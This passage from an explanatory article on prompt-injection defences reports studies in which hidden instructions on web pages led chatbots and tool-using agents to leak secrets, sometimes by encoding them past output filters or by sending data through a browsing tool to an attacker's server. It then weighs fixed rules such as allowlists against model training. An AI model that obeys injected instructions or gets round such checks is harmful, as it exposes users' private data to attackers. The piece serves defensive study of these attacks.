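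Rahman and Kim do not rank the first three because results varied a good deal between runs. SecAlign did work in their test on a standard injection of the kind it was trained to resist. The model refused all 20 times, while the same model without the training obeyed all 20 times. But SecAlign was trained on text tasks, and its resistance did not carry over to an agent with tools. The allowlist scored zero by definition because it blocks every address the attacker could use. The divided system kept the secret and still completed nine of ten ordinary tasks, though these were simple and did not require the page to influence what the agent did next.

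A filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret did worse than the allowlist because it missed the secret when the model encoded it. An improved version caught the encodings the researchers had planned for, but not all of those they had held back for a later test. An allowlist avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the message's content.

These tests used tool calls, so they do not directly measure leaks through rendered markdown, and all six models are old by the standards of late 2026. Rahman and Kim also tried some of their attacks on the ChatGPT product. None succeeded in 48 valid trials, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent. They could not tell whether a newer model, a filter or something else in the product prevented the attacks from succeeding. They checked only whether the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply, not whether ChatGPT would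 send it elsewhere.

A May 2026 study of the same product is less reassuring. Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, asked ChatGPT 5.3 to summarise web pages containing hidden instructions. The chatbot followed the instructions in 4 of 136 attempts (3 per cent) with an older injection technique, and in 121 of 168 (72 per cent) with their new one. These figures do not measure how often data leaked. The attacker had to guess roughly what the user would ask. All the trials were in Korean, and small changes of tone affected the results.

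In a separate test on ChatGPT 5.2, Yang and colleagues got the chatbot to use its web browsing tool to send an invented birth date to their server. They give no success rate. Their server logged the request on 3 February 2026, six days after OpenAI had described its check on addresses. The paper does not mention the check or explain how the request got past it.

The results of 0 in 48 and 121 in 168 can both be right, because the studies used different attacks and counted different things. Together they show that a low score on one set of attacks is a poor guide to the score on another. Neither study covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so the figures are not estimates for those models.

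The companies' own evidence includes few numbers. OpenAI says that most of the attempts it knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail because training leads the model to refuse. It also describes a 2025 attack, reported by outside researchers, that worked half the time in testing. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, reports that training has reduced the success of attacks on Gemini without making it less efficient at ordinary work. Google measures this by simulating attacks on products such as Gmail with a defence on and then off, but Gavish does not publish the results.

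### Fixed rules and trained models

Microsoft distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail, from probabilistic ones, which only make the attack less likely to succeed. A rule that a chatbot never displays external images is deterministic, while training the model is probabilistic.

The main argument for fixed rules is that an attacker cannot get past them with better wording. Rahman and Kim's attacks succeeded or failed depending on how they phrased a request, but phrasing does not affect an allowlist. A fixed rule also keeps working when the company changes its model. Gavish explains that Google can respond to a new attack faster by editing the settings for its fixed rules than by retraining a model.

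A rule covers only the routes that people thought of when they wrote it. Gemini's display rules did not apply to its browsing tool, and each tool a company adds to an assistant may need its own rules. Strict rules also block legitimate requests. An agent that could contact only five websites would be quite safe but of little use for research.

Training is the better defence where no one can write an exact rule. Injected instructions can make an assistant mislead its user, send a fraudulent message to a colleague or run a harmful command, and a ban on outside images prevents none of these. A model that recognises the manipulation could avoid all of them, even when the attack uses a tool that did not exist during training. The assistant could also keep showing images and links to the user.

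OpenAI doubts that anyone can reliably screen out the more sophisticated attacks before the model reads them. It compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and recommends designing systems so that a successful attack can do only limited damage. It compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer trains the worker to spot dishonest customers, but also limits how much the worker can refund, because some customers will deceive the worker anyway.

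The case for fixed rules is stronger for data theft through displayed images and links. The company can state the rule exactly, the user loses little, and an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until a model follows it. Preventing the other harms may have to depend more on training.

Vendors use both defences partly because they fail in different ways. Suppose a model follows one injected instruction in 20, and its display lets through one dangerous address in 100. If these failures were independent, one attack in 2,000 would succeed. But an attacker who found the gap in the display would use it every time, and one attack in 20 would then succeed. Combining the defences helps most against attackers who have not yet found such a gap, and may give the company time to notice them. Microsoft advises developers to expect some injections to succeed and to combine both kinds of defence.

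Training also reduces how often the rules interrupt users. OpenAI's software intervenes only after an injected instruction has led the model to try to send something, which the company says is rare. If the model followed injected instructions more often, users would see more warnings and probably read fewer of them.
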